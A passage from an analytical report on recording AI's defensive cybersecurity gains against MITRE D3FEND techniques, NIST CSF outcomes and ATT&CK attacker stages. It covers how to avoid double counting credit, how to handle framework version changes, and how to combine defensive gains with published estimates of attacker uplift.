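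Although the filter is listed under three techniques, its gain should be counted only once. Suppose a trial finds that the old filter keeps 900 of 1,000 phishing emails out of inboxes and the new one keeps out 960. The gain of 60 emails belongs under Email Filtering, because the trial measured what reached the inbox. Entering it under all three techniques would count those 60 emails as 180. If the trial had only measured whether the model classified emails correctly, the result would belong under Message Analysis. In either case, the entry should also include the number of legitimate emails that the filter held by mistake.

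Two tools can share a D3FEND code and still need separate rows. Microsoft's triage agent also performs Message Analysis, but Bono's trial of it can't fill this row because the trial measured how fast analysts found malicious emails that had already reached employees.

### A system that writes and tests patches

Systems like those in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patch flaws in source code and then check that the program still works. The closest D3FEND technique to writing the patch is Source Code Hardening (D3-SCH), which MITRE defines as making source code harder to exploit and less prone to error.

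Source Code Hardening (D3-SCH) includes 11 narrower techniques, and the right one depends on the patch. If a program crashes because it uses a null pointer (a variable that should hold a memory address but doesn't), the patch might add Null Pointer Checking (D3-NPC). If an attacker can enter a number so large that the program writes outside its allotted memory, the patch might add Integer Range Validation (D3-IRV). A system that writes many kinds of patches belongs under D3-SCH as a whole, unless its results are available separately for each kind.

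Patch testing is harder to place, but it is better recorded as support for D3-SCH than as Dynamic Analysis (D3-DA). Both patch testing and D3-DA involve running software to see what happens, but the purpose of D3-DA is to find out whether a file is malicious. Testing may be the more valuable half of the system, because so many patches for the challenge's flaws passed the automatic checks but failed human review. A map with only the D3-SCH entry would not separately show improvements in testing.

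Installing the patch is a separate countermeasure, Software Update (D3-SU), which MITRE's *Platform Hardening* defines as replacing old software on part of a computer system. A different organisation usually installs the patch, so the challenge's results belong under D3-SCH, as capability in a test, and are not evidence for D3-SU. If the AI system that wrote the patch also found the flaw, the discovery goes in the shared row for abilities that both attackers and defenders have.

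Older mappings can omit a match like this one. MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* lists no D3FEND technique for guidance to application developers, only a comment that a future release will define source code hardening. MITRE added the source code hardening techniques in December 2024. Readers who find a blank in a mapping should check the current list of techniques before concluding that D3FEND has no entry.

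### An assistant that summarises alerts

Suppose an AI assistant reads the alerts from a company's detection systems and briefly summarises each one for an analyst, covering which account logged in, from where, and what else happened around the same time. None of the 90 techniques that MITRE lists under Detect covers summarising alerts, and no technique under the other tactics is a closer match. Message Analysis covers only emails and instant messages, so it doesn't fit even though the assistant reads text.

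The gap exists because D3FEND focuses by design on the functions of security products that directly counter an adversary. Kaloroumakis and Smith distinguish these from administrative functions, which support the core functions.

D3FEND covers measures that involve digital artifacts, so it excludes staff training, which doesn't interact with any. A strong password policy counts because it changes how an organisation configures its systems. Alert summaries are excluded for a different reason, probably their supporting role, since an alert is stored on a computer and could well be a digital artifact.

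A small change in what the assistant does can qualify it for a D3FEND entry. Credential Compromise Scope Analysis (D3-CCSA) means using a system's login history to work out which credentials an attacker may have compromised. D3FEND puts it under Detect, although many analysts would call it investigation. The assistant performs D3-CCSA if it goes through the login history itself and lists the accounts at risk, but not if it only rewrites a list that another tool produced.

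Much of the labour AI saves therefore doesn't appear on a D3FEND map. For example, the time companies saved with Microsoft's security assistant can't be assigned to any one countermeasure, because the assistant helped with whole incidents. The same is true of the AI companion that analysts used for their tickets, and would be true of a tool that drafts progress reports during a recovery. A reader who saw only the D3FEND map might conclude that AI helps defenders almost entirely by inspecting and blocking things. The CSF has outcomes for much of the missing work, such as RS.MA-02 for triage and RS.AN-03 for establishing what happened.

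D3FEND might have recorded some of this. Kaloroumakis and Smith began with ten questions about each technology, including three about how people interact with it, what the user has to do, and how that interaction scales. The team found that answering all ten took too long and that many documents didn't contain the answers. It then organised the work around the data each technology takes in, and answered the original questions only where it could. Full answers to the three questions about people would have given the catalogue an obvious place to record a tool that halves the work of reading alerts.

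### Where to record supporting work

A separate "supports" label would keep these gains in the mapping. The alert assistant's row might read "supports Credential Revocation (D3-CR)", with the minutes saved per alert, and would be left out of the countermeasure totals. This keeps the measurement in its original unit without implying an effect on attackers. However, a net balance can't include minutes of reading time, so it will understate what AI does for defenders if the saved time helps analysts remove intruders sooner.

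The alternative is to credit the countermeasure that the tool supports. If the assistant's summary lets an analyst cancel the hospital accountant's stolen password after 25 minutes instead of 40, Credential Revocation happens 15 minutes sooner. The attacker then has 15 minutes less to use the password, and that reduction can be counted in a net balance.

The difficulty is that an alert assistant supports many countermeasures at once. Suppose the 20 hours a day saved in the earlier example of 300 alerts came from such an assistant:

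| Source of the alerts | Alerts a day | Credit if each gets the full saving | Credit in proportion to alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message Analysis | 200 | 20 hours | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| User Behavior Analysis | 80 | 20 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Process Analysis | 20 | 20 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Total | 300 | 60 hours | 20 hours |

Crediting each of the three techniques with the full saving counts it three times. Splitting the saving among them by number of alerts gives the right total, but still doesn't show that any of them caught an attacker sooner.

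The label is the better default. A countermeasure should get credit only when a study has measured that countermeasure's own result, such as the time from an alert to a cancelled credential. The "supports" row can then go without a number, so the same minutes don't count twice. This strict rule will keep most labour savings out of the balance for now, but the hours saved can still appear beside it for managers deciding how many analysts they need.

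### Where D3FEND's techniques come from

Kaloroumakis and Smith first tried working down from broad models of defence to specific countermeasures. Their team struggled to agree on terms, and the results depended too much on each person's background. They had more success working up from documents that described particular technologies. They favoured patents because inventors have to explain how a technology works in order to protect it, whereas vendors' white papers and marketing material rarely explain this well. They also used academic papers, technical specifications, product documentation and MITRE's own collection of detection methods.

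A patent shows that someone described a method, but not that anyone uses it. Kaloroumakis and Smith cite an estimate that 40% of patented inventions in the US go unused, about half of those because the owner only wants to block competitors or have something to bargain with. They deliberately included unused methods in D3FEND, partly in the hope that someone would turn them into products.

Some current D3FEND entries still have few supporting references. The only reference for Email Filtering is a patent on anonymous remailing and filtering, and MITRE's *Content Quarantine* and *Software Update* also list one patent each. MITRE notes that these references don't imply any product has a specific function. Email filtering and software updates are common, so a single patent doesn't mean that a technique is rare, but a D3FEND entry is no evidence that a technique is in use or that it works.

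The choice of patents also affected how many techniques each tactic has. The team began with companies that sell detection products, because it knew that area best. This may partly explain why Detect has 90 techniques and Evict only 19.

### Why a count of techniques doesn't measure strength

D3FEND's entries contain a definition and references, and often an explanation, related artifacts and points to consider, but no score for effectiveness. On its project page, MITRE describes this kind of knowledge as essential for estimating where a countermeasure would work and identifying its strengths and weaknesses, which leaves the estimate to the user. The Email Filtering entry comes closest to a statement about effectiveness, but it includes only a note that effectiveness depends on how complete the filter's policies are.

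Products classified under the same technique can differ a great deal. Kaloroumakis and Smith give the example of Process Code Segment Verification, which checks that a running program's code in memory is what it should be. Over two decades, several vendors approached this in very different ways, from software agents on the machine to changes in the compiler that builds the program. Kaloroumakis and Smith suggest asking each vendor when its product makes the check, where it keeps the trusted copy, and what happens if the code doesn't match. The technique's name doesn't include these details, which would help a buyer compare the products.

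The number of techniques to which AI applies is a poor measure of how much it helps, because techniques can overlap. Under MITRE's *Content Filtering*, for example, File Magic Byte Verification checks magic numbers, the bytes at the start of many files that identify their format. Two other techniques, File Internal Structure Verification and File Metadata Value Verification, have identical definitions that also mention checking magic numbers. This one simple check could therefore count as three techniques, or four if the count includes Content Filtering itself, as MITRE's total of 14 does. An AI tool that performed the check no better than an old script would then score higher than a model that read emails far better than the previous filter.

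Another problem with percentages is that MITRE keeps adding techniques. In March 2026 it added Radiation Hardening, which protects electronics from ionising radiation, to the Harden tactic. This slightly lowered the share of Harden techniques that AI touches, even though what AI can do had not changed.

The numbers on D3FEND's own chart are also easy to misread. In the version that Kaloroumakis and Smith describe, the number beside a technique was how many source documents the team had analysed for it.

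### Reaching D3FEND from a CSF outcome

MITRE's *Mappings* page lists three mappings to D3FEND, none of them from the CSF. The two are usually connected through SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of specific security and privacy safeguards, known as controls. NIST links CSF outcomes to these controls, and MITRE links the controls to D3FEND techniques.

Patching is a fairly simple example:

1. The CSF outcome is PR.PS-02, on maintaining, replacing and removing software. myctrl.tools' *PR.PS-02*, a third-party reference page, includes routine and emergency patching among its activities and uses NIST's crosswalk to reach SP 800-53.
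2. The natural control to look for is SI-2, which covers fixing flaws. MITRE's *Update Software* (2019) lists SI-2 beside its advice on updating industrial systems.
3. The D3FEND technique that matches installing a patch is Software Update (D3-SU).

Most routes branch more than this one. MITRE's *Semantic D3FEND Mappings to DISA Common Control Index (CCI)* (2022) links D3FEND to a list of requirements from the US Defense Information Systems Agency. One requirement, to use automated mechanisms to support account management, maps to at least three techniques across two tactics: Account Locking under Evict, and Domain Account Monitoring and Local Account Monitoring under Detect.

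MITRE labels each of these links "broader", presumably because the requirement covers more than the technique does. An AI tool that spots misused accounts could improve both kinds of monitoring without locking any accounts, so the shared requirement doesn't justify recording a gain for all three techniques.

The branching multiplies when the chain has two links. If an outcome leads to five controls and each control leads to four techniques, the crosswalk produces up to 20 candidate techniques, though the tool may perform only one. The verb and object from the first step of the procedure eliminate the other 19. MITRE describes its mappings as helping users navigate between data sets. The crosswalk is useful for that, but it can't establish that a gain measured at one end applies at the other.

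Some routes also stop before they reach D3FEND. In a comment in its mapping of ATT&CK mitigations, MITRE places user training outside D3FEND's scope, so an AI tool that runs phishing exercises for staff has a CSF outcome but no countermeasure. Policies often have no countermeasure either. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 MAPPING SCOPE*, part of a parallel project that links SP 800-53 to ATT&CK, also excludes management controls because they depend on each organisation's policies and procedures.

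### Matching CSF functions to D3FEND tactics

The functions and tactics match only roughly:

| CSF function | Nearest D3FEND tactics | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | None | D3FEND has no techniques for setting policy or accepting risk |
| Identify | Model | Model describes systems and risks, but not how an organisation improves its security programme |
| Protect | Harden and part of Isolate | Staff training has no technique |
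| Detect | Detect and Deceive | Summarising alerts has no technique |
| Respond | Evict and part of Isolate | Managing an incident and reporting on it have no techniques, and some investigation is under Detect |
| Recover | Restore | Keeping people informed during a recovery has no technique |

Isolate serves both Protect and Respond because defenders can put up a barrier before or during an attack. MITRE makes this explicit for Access Mediation (D3-AMED), where refusing a request may prevent initial access or end access that someone already has. Under this one code, a bank's AI tool would serve Protect if it refused a suspicious login from a contractor's account, and Respond if it allowed the login but cut off access an hour later because of an alert.

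*Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response in Security Orchestration Automation* (Huang, Robin and colleagues, 2025) uses D3FEND techniques as building blocks for automatic responses to attacks already under way. In one example, a compromised server keeps looking up the attacker's changing internet address, and the defender blocks the lookups with DNS Denylisting (D3-DNSDL), an Isolate technique. A company could also use this technique to block known malicious domains before any attack, which would fall under the CSF's Protect function. The D3FEND tactic alone doesn't determine which CSF function a tool serves, so each row of the map needs a CSF code as well as a D3FEND code.

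The D3FEND techniques closest to Govern are Organization Mapping (D3-OM), which records people, roles and groups, and Operational Risk Assessment (D3-ORA), which identifies risks to an organisation's activities. MITRE puts both under Model. They could inform a board's decision about how much risk to accept, but they don't cover the decision itself. An AI tool that checks suppliers' contracts for missing security terms should keep its CSF entry, GV.SC-05, with its D3FEND cell marked "out of scope". Marking the cell "no study found" would wrongly suggest that more research could fill it.

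## Linking countermeasures to attacker stages

D3FEND links a countermeasure to an attack when both act on the same digital artifact, and ATT&CK lists the stages the attack belongs to. The link means only that the countermeasure might work against the attack, so an analyst can use it to decide where to enter a defensive gain but not to estimate the gain's size. One countermeasure often links to attacks at several stages. An analyst judging a single stage can credit the countermeasure with its full effect there, but has to divide the credit among the stages before adding them together.

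### How D3FEND infers a link

Linking attacks to countermeasures by hand would be slow, because the current lists contain about 190,000 possible pairs. Kaloroumakis and Smith designed D3FEND to infer the links instead:

1. MITRE records what an attack technique does to a digital artifact, for example that it produces, accesses or installs it.
2. Separately, MITRE records what a countermeasure does to an artifact, for example that it analyses it.
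3. If the same artifact appears in both records, D3FEND infers a link between the attack and the countermeasure.

An analyst then looks up the attack technique in ATT&CK to find its tactic, which serves as the stage.

In Huang and colleagues' DNS Denylisting example, the shared artifact is the compromised server's outbound DNS lookup traffic. Dynamic Resolution, the attack technique that produces this traffic, belongs to Command and Control, so DNS Denylisting is linked to that stage.

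D3FEND arranges artifacts from general to specific. For instance, the configuration file of a Linux background service is a kind of configuration file, which is a kind of file. Users can therefore search for countermeasures that act on files in general or on one exact type. A general search gives weaker matches. Searching for "file" would match an attack that plants a script with a countermeasure that only checks office documents.

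The inference also depends on accurate records. If MITRE attached the wrong artifact to an attack, the attack would gain a false link to every countermeasure that acts on that artifact.

Even a correct link may be useless at a particular stage, because the defender can't always access the artifact. Kaloroumakis and Smith count objects on the attacker's computer as digital artifacts, and note that what defenders can observe depends on their vantage point. An attacker who hides an exploit in a PDF creates an artifact during Weaponization, but the target's file scanner can't examine it until Delivery. Before entering a gain at a stage, an analyst should check that the defender can access the artifact then.

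### What "may-detect" means

Hasan, Shajeeb and colleagues (2025), in *ISADM*, use D3FEND's links in a method for modelling threats to banks. One of their examples is Spearphishing Attachment, in which the attacker emails a malicious file to a chosen target. ATT&CK lists it under Initial Access. The attack produces inbound mail traffic and the email itself, and through these artifacts D3FEND links it to tens of countermeasures. Each link has a label:

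| Label | Countermeasure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| may-detect | Dynamic Analysis | Opens the attachment in a sealed test environment and watches what happens |
| may-isolate | Content Quarantine | Keeps the file away from the user |
| may-evict | File Eviction | Deletes the email |
| may-harden | File Encryption | Encrypts the email file |

The word "may" is important because the inference requires only that a countermeasure act on the same artifact as the attack. File Encryption is on the list for that reason. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a file, but it's hard to see how it would stop an employee from opening a malicious attachment.

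Dynamic Analysis is a much more sensible match, but its link doesn't include a success rate either. Suppose a company's old test environment catches 700 of 1,000 malicious attachments, and a new one that uses AI catches 850. Both perform Dynamic Analysis, so both have the same "may-detect" link to the same attack, as would a product that performed it and caught nothing. The gain of 15 percentage points appears only in the test results.

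A link between a countermeasure and an attacker stage doesn't show whether the countermeasure acts in time. File Eviction is linked to Initial Access even if the mail system deletes the email only after an employee has opened the attachment. The map therefore needs to record separately when the countermeasure took effect.

In ISADM, Hasan and colleagues scored each attack technique by counting how many of the attacker groups known for targeting financial organisations use it. Spearphishing Attachment scored 15 and Malicious File, in which a user opens a harmful file, scored 16. These scores help a bank decide which attacks to prepare for, but they don't measure how often Dynamic Analysis or any other countermeasure stops those attacks.

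Codes copied from a published map also need checking. Hasan and colleagues list D3-ER as "Email Restoration" under the Restore tactic, but MITRE uses that code for Email Removal, which belongs to Evict. An analyst who relied on their label would record a tool that deletes phishing emails as one that restores them.

### Earlier grids for both sides

Three other methods put attacks and defences on one grid without using artifacts to link them. The oldest is Hutchins and colleagues' 2011 courses-of-action matrix. The US government's .govCAR reviews compare the defences of federal networks with known attacker actions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense rates security products against ATT&CK.

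| Method | What it rates | Scale | Who does the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses-of-action matrix | A defender's tools at each phase of the kill chain | The matrix names tools without scoring them; a companion chart marks each phase as having no defence, detection or mitigation | The defender's own analysts |
| .govCAR | Security capabilities against each attacker action | None, limited, moderate or significant, with "not applicable" as a further option | Government reviewers |
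| Center for Threat-Informed Defense mappings | Security features of commercial platforms against each ATT&CK technique | Minimal, partial or significant, separately for protecting, detecting and responding | The Center's researchers |

The matrix from Hutchins and colleagues has 42 cells, 22 of which contain a tool. The column for destroying the attacker's capability is empty. Some tools appear more than once. Firewall rules can block the attacker during reconnaissance and again during command and control, and intrusion detection software on a machine covers both exploitation and installation. If AI improved that software, the matrix would show which two cells to update, but not how to divide the improvement between them.

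The .govCAR method comes closest to linking the CSF to attacker behaviour. According to *CDM Program* (2020), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reviewers start from a representative network and score each of its capabilities against each attacker action, under each of the five CSF functions that existed at the time. They then combine the scores in a coverage map. The scale in the table comes from *Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats*, which describes this type of review and defines coverage as the ability to protect against, detect or respond to an attacker's action.

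Such a map can show, for example, that a network has significant protection against malicious attachments but only limited detection of stolen passwords. It can't show how much AI contributed, because it rates the whole capability. A reviewer could rate the network before and after an AI upgrade, but a change from "limited" to "moderate" would show only that the capability had improved, not by how much. If the old tool already had a "significant" rating, even a large improvement might not show up.

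The ratings are also ordinal, so a coverage map can't add them up. Two tools with limited coverage of the same action don't necessarily provide moderate coverage together, since both may catch the same easy cases. Taking the highest rating for each action is safer.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's ratings have the same limits, but its separate scores for protecting, detecting and responding are useful because a product can detect an attack well and still be unable to stop it. Hasan and colleagues point out that another of the Center's mappings, for financial firms, links security controls directly to attack techniques and isn't based on artifacts. A direct link can reflect an expert's knowledge of a product, but it's harder for someone else to check than a link that names the email or file involved.

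### A thesis that scores countermeasures by stage

In the master's thesis *A Decision Support System for Optimal Security Posture via Defensive Measures Prioritization* (Politecnico di Torino), Aksadi (2025) tries to calculate a score from D3FEND's links. One part of the system follows each countermeasure's artifacts to attack techniques, then to ATT&CK tactics, and finally to the phases of the Unified Kill Chain, a more detailed list of attack phases. It averages preset scores for those phases. The system then takes a weighted average of this result and scores for other factors, such as which systems the organisation needs to protect.

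The method isn't suitable for measuring defensive gains because the phase scores reflect chosen priorities, and the thesis doesn't test whether highly ranked countermeasures stop more attacks. Averaging can also lower a countermeasure's score because it is useful at more phases. If one phase scores 9 and another scores 3, a countermeasure that works only at the first averages 9, while one that works equally well at both averages 6.

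The thesis gives some very different countermeasures the same score. In a ransomware scenario, the top three all scored 9.63: detecting unusual groupings in network traffic, detecting odd protocol data and detecting remote sessions. The same three all scored 9.99 in a scenario about an attack on an online shop. The pseudo-code for the kill chain part also uses a value that it never defines, and it never updates the countermeasures' starting scores. The thesis may still help a security team find countermeasures to consider, but its numbers shouldn't go into a map of measured gains.

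### Dividing one gain among several stages

It is normal for a countermeasure to link to many attacks. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025), which maps ATT&CK techniques to defensive tasks for securing the software supply chain, describes a set of 251 links between 94 attack techniques and 42 tasks, an average of about six techniques per task. An attack technique can also belong to several stages, as *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) notes. It adds that closely related techniques often rely on the same low-level operations, so a defender who sees the operation may not know which stage the attacker has reached.

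Here is an example with invented figures. A company's old tool stops 40 of every 100 attempts to misuse employees' accounts, and a new AI tool stops 70. The gain is 30 percentage points. The countermeasure links to 12 attack techniques across three stages, and there are three ways to give it credit:

| Stage | Linked techniques | Share of attackers' attempts | Full credit | Divided by links | Divided by attacker use |
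|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6 | 10% | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Initial Access | 4 | 70% | 30 | 10 | 21 |
| Lateral Movement | 2 | 20% | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 100% | Not valid | 30 | 30 |

Full credit is the right choice when analyzing a single stage. If the tool works equally well at every stage, it stops 30 more of every 100 attempts at Lateral Movement, regardless of what happens at the other stages. Calculating the net balance for one stage requires this figure.

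The three full credits can't be added, because each 30 refers to a different set of attempts. Their sum would be 90, and since the old tool already stopped 40, the new one would have to stop 130 of every 100 attempts.

Dividing by attacker use puts all the figures on the same base. Of every 100 attempts, 70 are at Initial Access. Stopping 30% more of those means stopping 21 more attempts. The same calculation gives 3 for Persistence and 6 for Lateral Movement, and these can be added because they are all parts of the same 100 attempts. In general:

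Credit at a stage = gain at that stage × share of attempts at that stage

Dividing credit by links makes each stage's share depend on how finely MITRE divides its techniques. Persistence gets half the credit in the example because it has half the links, even though only a tenth of the attempts happen there. If MITRE split the two Lateral Movement techniques into four, that stage's credit would rise from 5 to about 8.6 points, even with the same tool and the same attackers.

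The new tool helps most with Persistence according to the link-based figures, but the attacker-use figures put Initial Access far ahead. The attacker-use figures are better if a company wants to know where the tool stops the most attempts, but they don't measure how much damage those attempts would have done. Blocking one move to a server full of patient records could matter more than blocking several logins.

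Full credit and division by use both assume that the tool is equally good at every stage, which an overall gain of 30 points doesn't establish. The gain could be 10 points at Persistence, 30 at Initial Access and 40 at Lateral Movement, because weighting these by use gives credits of 1, 21 and 8, which still total 30. Full credit of 30 at Persistence would then be three times too high. A study that reports results by stage is therefore much more useful than one that reports only the overall gain, and its results should replace the assumption.

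### Where the shares of attacker use come from

The example uses shares of attempts, but published data often counts something else. ISADM's scores, for instance, count groups, so a group that used a stolen account once in 2019 adds as much to the score as one that uses stolen accounts every week. Group counts can give a rough idea of which attacks are common, but they aren't a substitute for the share of attempts.

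One attempt can also count at two stages. Hasan and colleagues give Scheduled Task, in which an attacker sets a program to run automatically, a score of 10 under both Persistence and Privilege Escalation. This is reasonable in a list of threats for each stage, but adding the two scores would give 20 uses when both scores come from the same 10 groups.

The stage assigned to a technique can also depend on the analyst. In an example about a bank's backups, Hasan and colleagues put Valid Accounts, the use of stolen or misused accounts, under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, but in their case study of the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, they associate it with Credential Access. They acknowledge that the frameworks don't always align and recommend using the closest match along with an analyst's judgement.

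Each attempt should count only once in a total across stages. An analyst could assign it to the earliest stage at which it helped the attacker, or split it equally among all the stages at which it helped. Either rule works if the analyst states it and applies it to every countermeasure. The shares also need a date and a source, because attackers change their methods and public reports omit attacks that nobody noticed.

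If no usable data exists, the safest option is to enter the gain once and list the stages it might affect. Dividing it among the links would fill the cells, but readers could easily mistake the results for measurements.

### When several countermeasures stop the same attack

Credit can also be miscounted when several countermeasures address the same technique. Spearphishing Attachment has tens of possible countermeasures, and their effects overlap. Suppose an AI tool that reads messages catches 60 of 100 malicious emails, and a test environment for attachments catches 50. Together they catch 60 if the AI tool already catches everything the test environment does, 80 if their successes are independent, and 100 if each catches everything the other misses.

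If two tools catch 60 and 50 of the same 100 emails, adding their results gives an impossible total of 110. A sum below 100 may also be too high, so a map should use a test of the tools combined where one exists, and can otherwise give the possible range. The company should do the same calculation for its old tools, since the AI gain is the difference between the two combined results.

### How new versions break comparisons

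A stage-by-stage map can change even when no defence has become stronger or weaker. MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in version 19, released on 28 April 2026. MITRE counted 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for business networks in that version, and 227 and 479 in version 20, which followed on 13 October.

D3FEND adopts new ATT&CK versions later. MITRE's change log gives these dates for 2026:

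| Date | ATT&CK | D3FEND |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | | Adopts version 18.1 |
| 28 April | Version 19 comes out | Still uses 18.1 |
| 31 July | | Adopts version 19.0 |
| 13 October | Version 20 comes out | Still uses 19.0 |

For about three months, then, anyone who combined the latest ATT&CK tactics with D3FEND's links was using two different sets of stages. D3FEND had not adopted ATT&CK version 20 by the end of November. ATT&CK techniques that first appeared in October, including those involving AI, may therefore have no D3FEND links yet.

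MITRE also corrects the links themselves. In 2022 it revised which artifacts are linked to Brute Force, the technique of guessing passwords repeatedly, and a search from one countermeasure then found attacks it had previously missed. In 2023 it fixed a software error that had produced some false or redundant links. In March 2026 it expanded its records for several attack techniques, including encrypting data to cause harm, as ransomware does. After such a change, a countermeasure could appear to help at a new stage even though the product hasn't changed.

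The remedy is to fix the versions for any comparison and recalculate the older map. Suppose a company has an invented map from 2025 with 12 points of credit under Defense Evasion, divided by attacker use. Its 2026 map has 11 points under Stealth and 3 under Defense Impairment. Someone who treated Stealth as the new name for Defense Evasion would see a fall from 12 to 11. Recalculating the old map gives a different answer:

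| Evidence | ATT&CK version | Defense Evasion | Stealth | Defense Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18.1 | 12 | | |
| 2025, recalculated | 19.0 | | 9 | 3 |
| 2026 | 19.0 | | 11 | 3 |

The credit for Stealth rose by 2 points. The first two rows differ only because of the framework, and the last two differ because of the evidence.

The company can do this recalculation only if it kept its results and usage data by attack technique. If it stored only the 12 points for Defense Evasion, it couldn't split them into 9 and 3. It could still add the 2026 credits for Stealth and Defense Impairment and compare the total of 14 with the earlier 12, as long as the two new tactics cover roughly the same techniques as the old one. It couldn't add full credits this way, because combining them requires an average weighted by attacker use.

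Each map should state the two framework versions and the date of the attacker data. In early December 2026, the matching versions were ATT&CK 19.0 and D3FEND 1.6.0. If an estimate of attacker uplift exists only for Defense Evasion, the analyst has to combine the two newer tactics on the defensive side or leave the comparison blank.

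## Calculating a net balance for one stage

A net balance describes what happens when both attackers and defenders have AI. Published estimates of attacker uplift usually leave out the defender's AI, and most measurements of defensive gain don't include an attacker. Combining them requires an assumption about how the two effects interact, and when the effects are of similar size, that assumption can determine which side the balance favors.

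### Chance of success, cost and time

An analyst has to measure the effects of the attacker's AI and the defender's AI on the same outcome for the attacker, usually the chance of success, cost or time.

| Unit | Needed from the attacker's side | Needed from the defender's side |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | The share of attempts that get through the stage, with and without AI, against a stated defence | The share of the same attempts that the defence stops, with and without AI |
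| Cost | Labour, computing and equipment, including what failed attempts cost | The extra spending the defence forces on the attacker, not the price of the defence |
| Time | How long the stage takes, and how much this varies | How long defenders take to notice and stop the attacker, and how much this varies |

The chance of success is the measure closest to what a victim cares about, but it depends on what counts as an attempt. If each phishing email has an independent 1% chance of working, a campaign of 300 emails works about 95% of the time. A filter that halves the chance per email lowers the campaign's chance only to about 78%. Both sides' figures therefore have to use the same unit, either emails or campaigns.

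Cost can favour the attacker even when the chance of success favours the defender. Suppose that without AI on either side, an attempt costs $300 and succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs $1,000 on average. With AI on both sides, the chance of success falls to 25%, but an attempt costs only $150, so each success costs $600. An attacker with $3,000 can therefore expect five successes instead of three.

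Response time matters mainly because defenders need to act before the intruder finishes, and an average can hide how often they do. Suppose an intruder needs an hour to get from an infected laptop to a server. The defenders respond within 20 minutes by day and five hours at night, and half of all intrusions happen at night. An AI tool that cuts the night response to two hours lowers the average from 160 minutes to 70, but the intruder still reaches the server before the defenders respond in every night intrusion. An analyst who knows the full spread of times on both sides can calculate the intruder's chance of success, which is the share of intrusions in which the intruder finishes first.

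### How researchers estimate attacker uplift

The two most detailed methods start from the cost of an attack and from its chance of success. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, developed the cost-based method at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They compare it to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of a basket of groceries. It has four steps:

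1. Choose the basket. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types of attack, including phishing and malware.
2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the phases that cost attackers the most effort.
3. Test an AI model on tasks from those phases, and compare its time and success rate with those of people or ordinary tools.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could lower attackers' costs.

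For the second step, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the direct expenses and days of work by a Google security expert of median skill needed to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average, compared with 8% for Delivery. An AI that halved the resources needed for Weaponization would therefore save the attacker about 18% of the total, more than one that eliminated those needed for Delivery.

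However, the averages are fragile. Actions on Objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached many organisations through a software supplier. Only one or two experts estimated the costs of each attack, and all of them worked at the same company.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges and is now several generations old. Their suggestion to judge a defence by the cost it imposes on attackers who use AI at each phase is more useful for calculating a net balance. It would measure defensive gains in the same unit as attackers' gains, but almost none of the measured gains in detection or patching are expressed as costs to attackers.

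*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, estimates attackers' chances of success in nine scenarios, such as a ransomware gang attacking small businesses. The model for each scenario calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

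An estimator gives the chance that the attacker succeeds at each ATT&CK tactic the attack requires, assuming the previous tactic worked. The model multiplies these chances to get the attack's chance of success. With invented figures, an attack that requires three tactics with chances of 60%, 50% and 80% succeeds 24% of the time. If AI raises the second chance to 70%, the attack succeeds about 34% of the time.

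To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how these figures would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from BountyBench or particular hacking puzzles from Cybench. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for the small-business ransomware scenario, then revised them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five fictional experts. A simulation then drew thousands of values from the estimators' ranges to show how uncertain the totals were.

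In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It helped most with the tactics Execution, Impact and Initial Access. But in the one scenario that both human experts and Claude assessed, the experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated, because the "state of the art" in the study was a model that solved 55% of Cybench, and by July 2026 the best score on a hard version of the test was 94%.

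A stage can also show no uplift because of how the model works. In some scenarios, Murray and colleagues fix the chance of success for Reconnaissance, Resource Development or Defense Evasion at 100%. AI's help with researching targets then appears as a higher chance of success at a later tactic, such as Initial Access. An analyst who compared defensive gains with these estimates one stage at a time would have no offensive uplift to subtract from a gain at Reconnaissance, and would subtract too much at Initial Access.

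Murray and colleagues don't model defenders' AI, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Their estimates therefore cover a world in which neither side has AI and one in which only the attacker does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also leaves out defensive AI, setting its effect to zero. It describes the result as "gross, not net harm" and calls a parallel model of defensive AI necessary work. It argues that this omission matters most for common attacks, where defenders' AI is most mature, but says this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

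### Why a price in dollars isn't enough

Attackers and defenders both pay for AI, so dollars might serve as a common unit. Kassianik and colleagues measured what AI agents cost on an attack test and a defense test, using the same software for both. Each agent tried every task three times, and a try ended in failure if it cost more than a set limit, usually $2.10.

| | Attack: Cybench | Defence: Splunk investigations |
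|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a hacking puzzle and submit the hidden text that proves it | Search the logs of two recorded attacks and answer questions |
| Size | 39 challenges | 31 questions worth 10,300 points |
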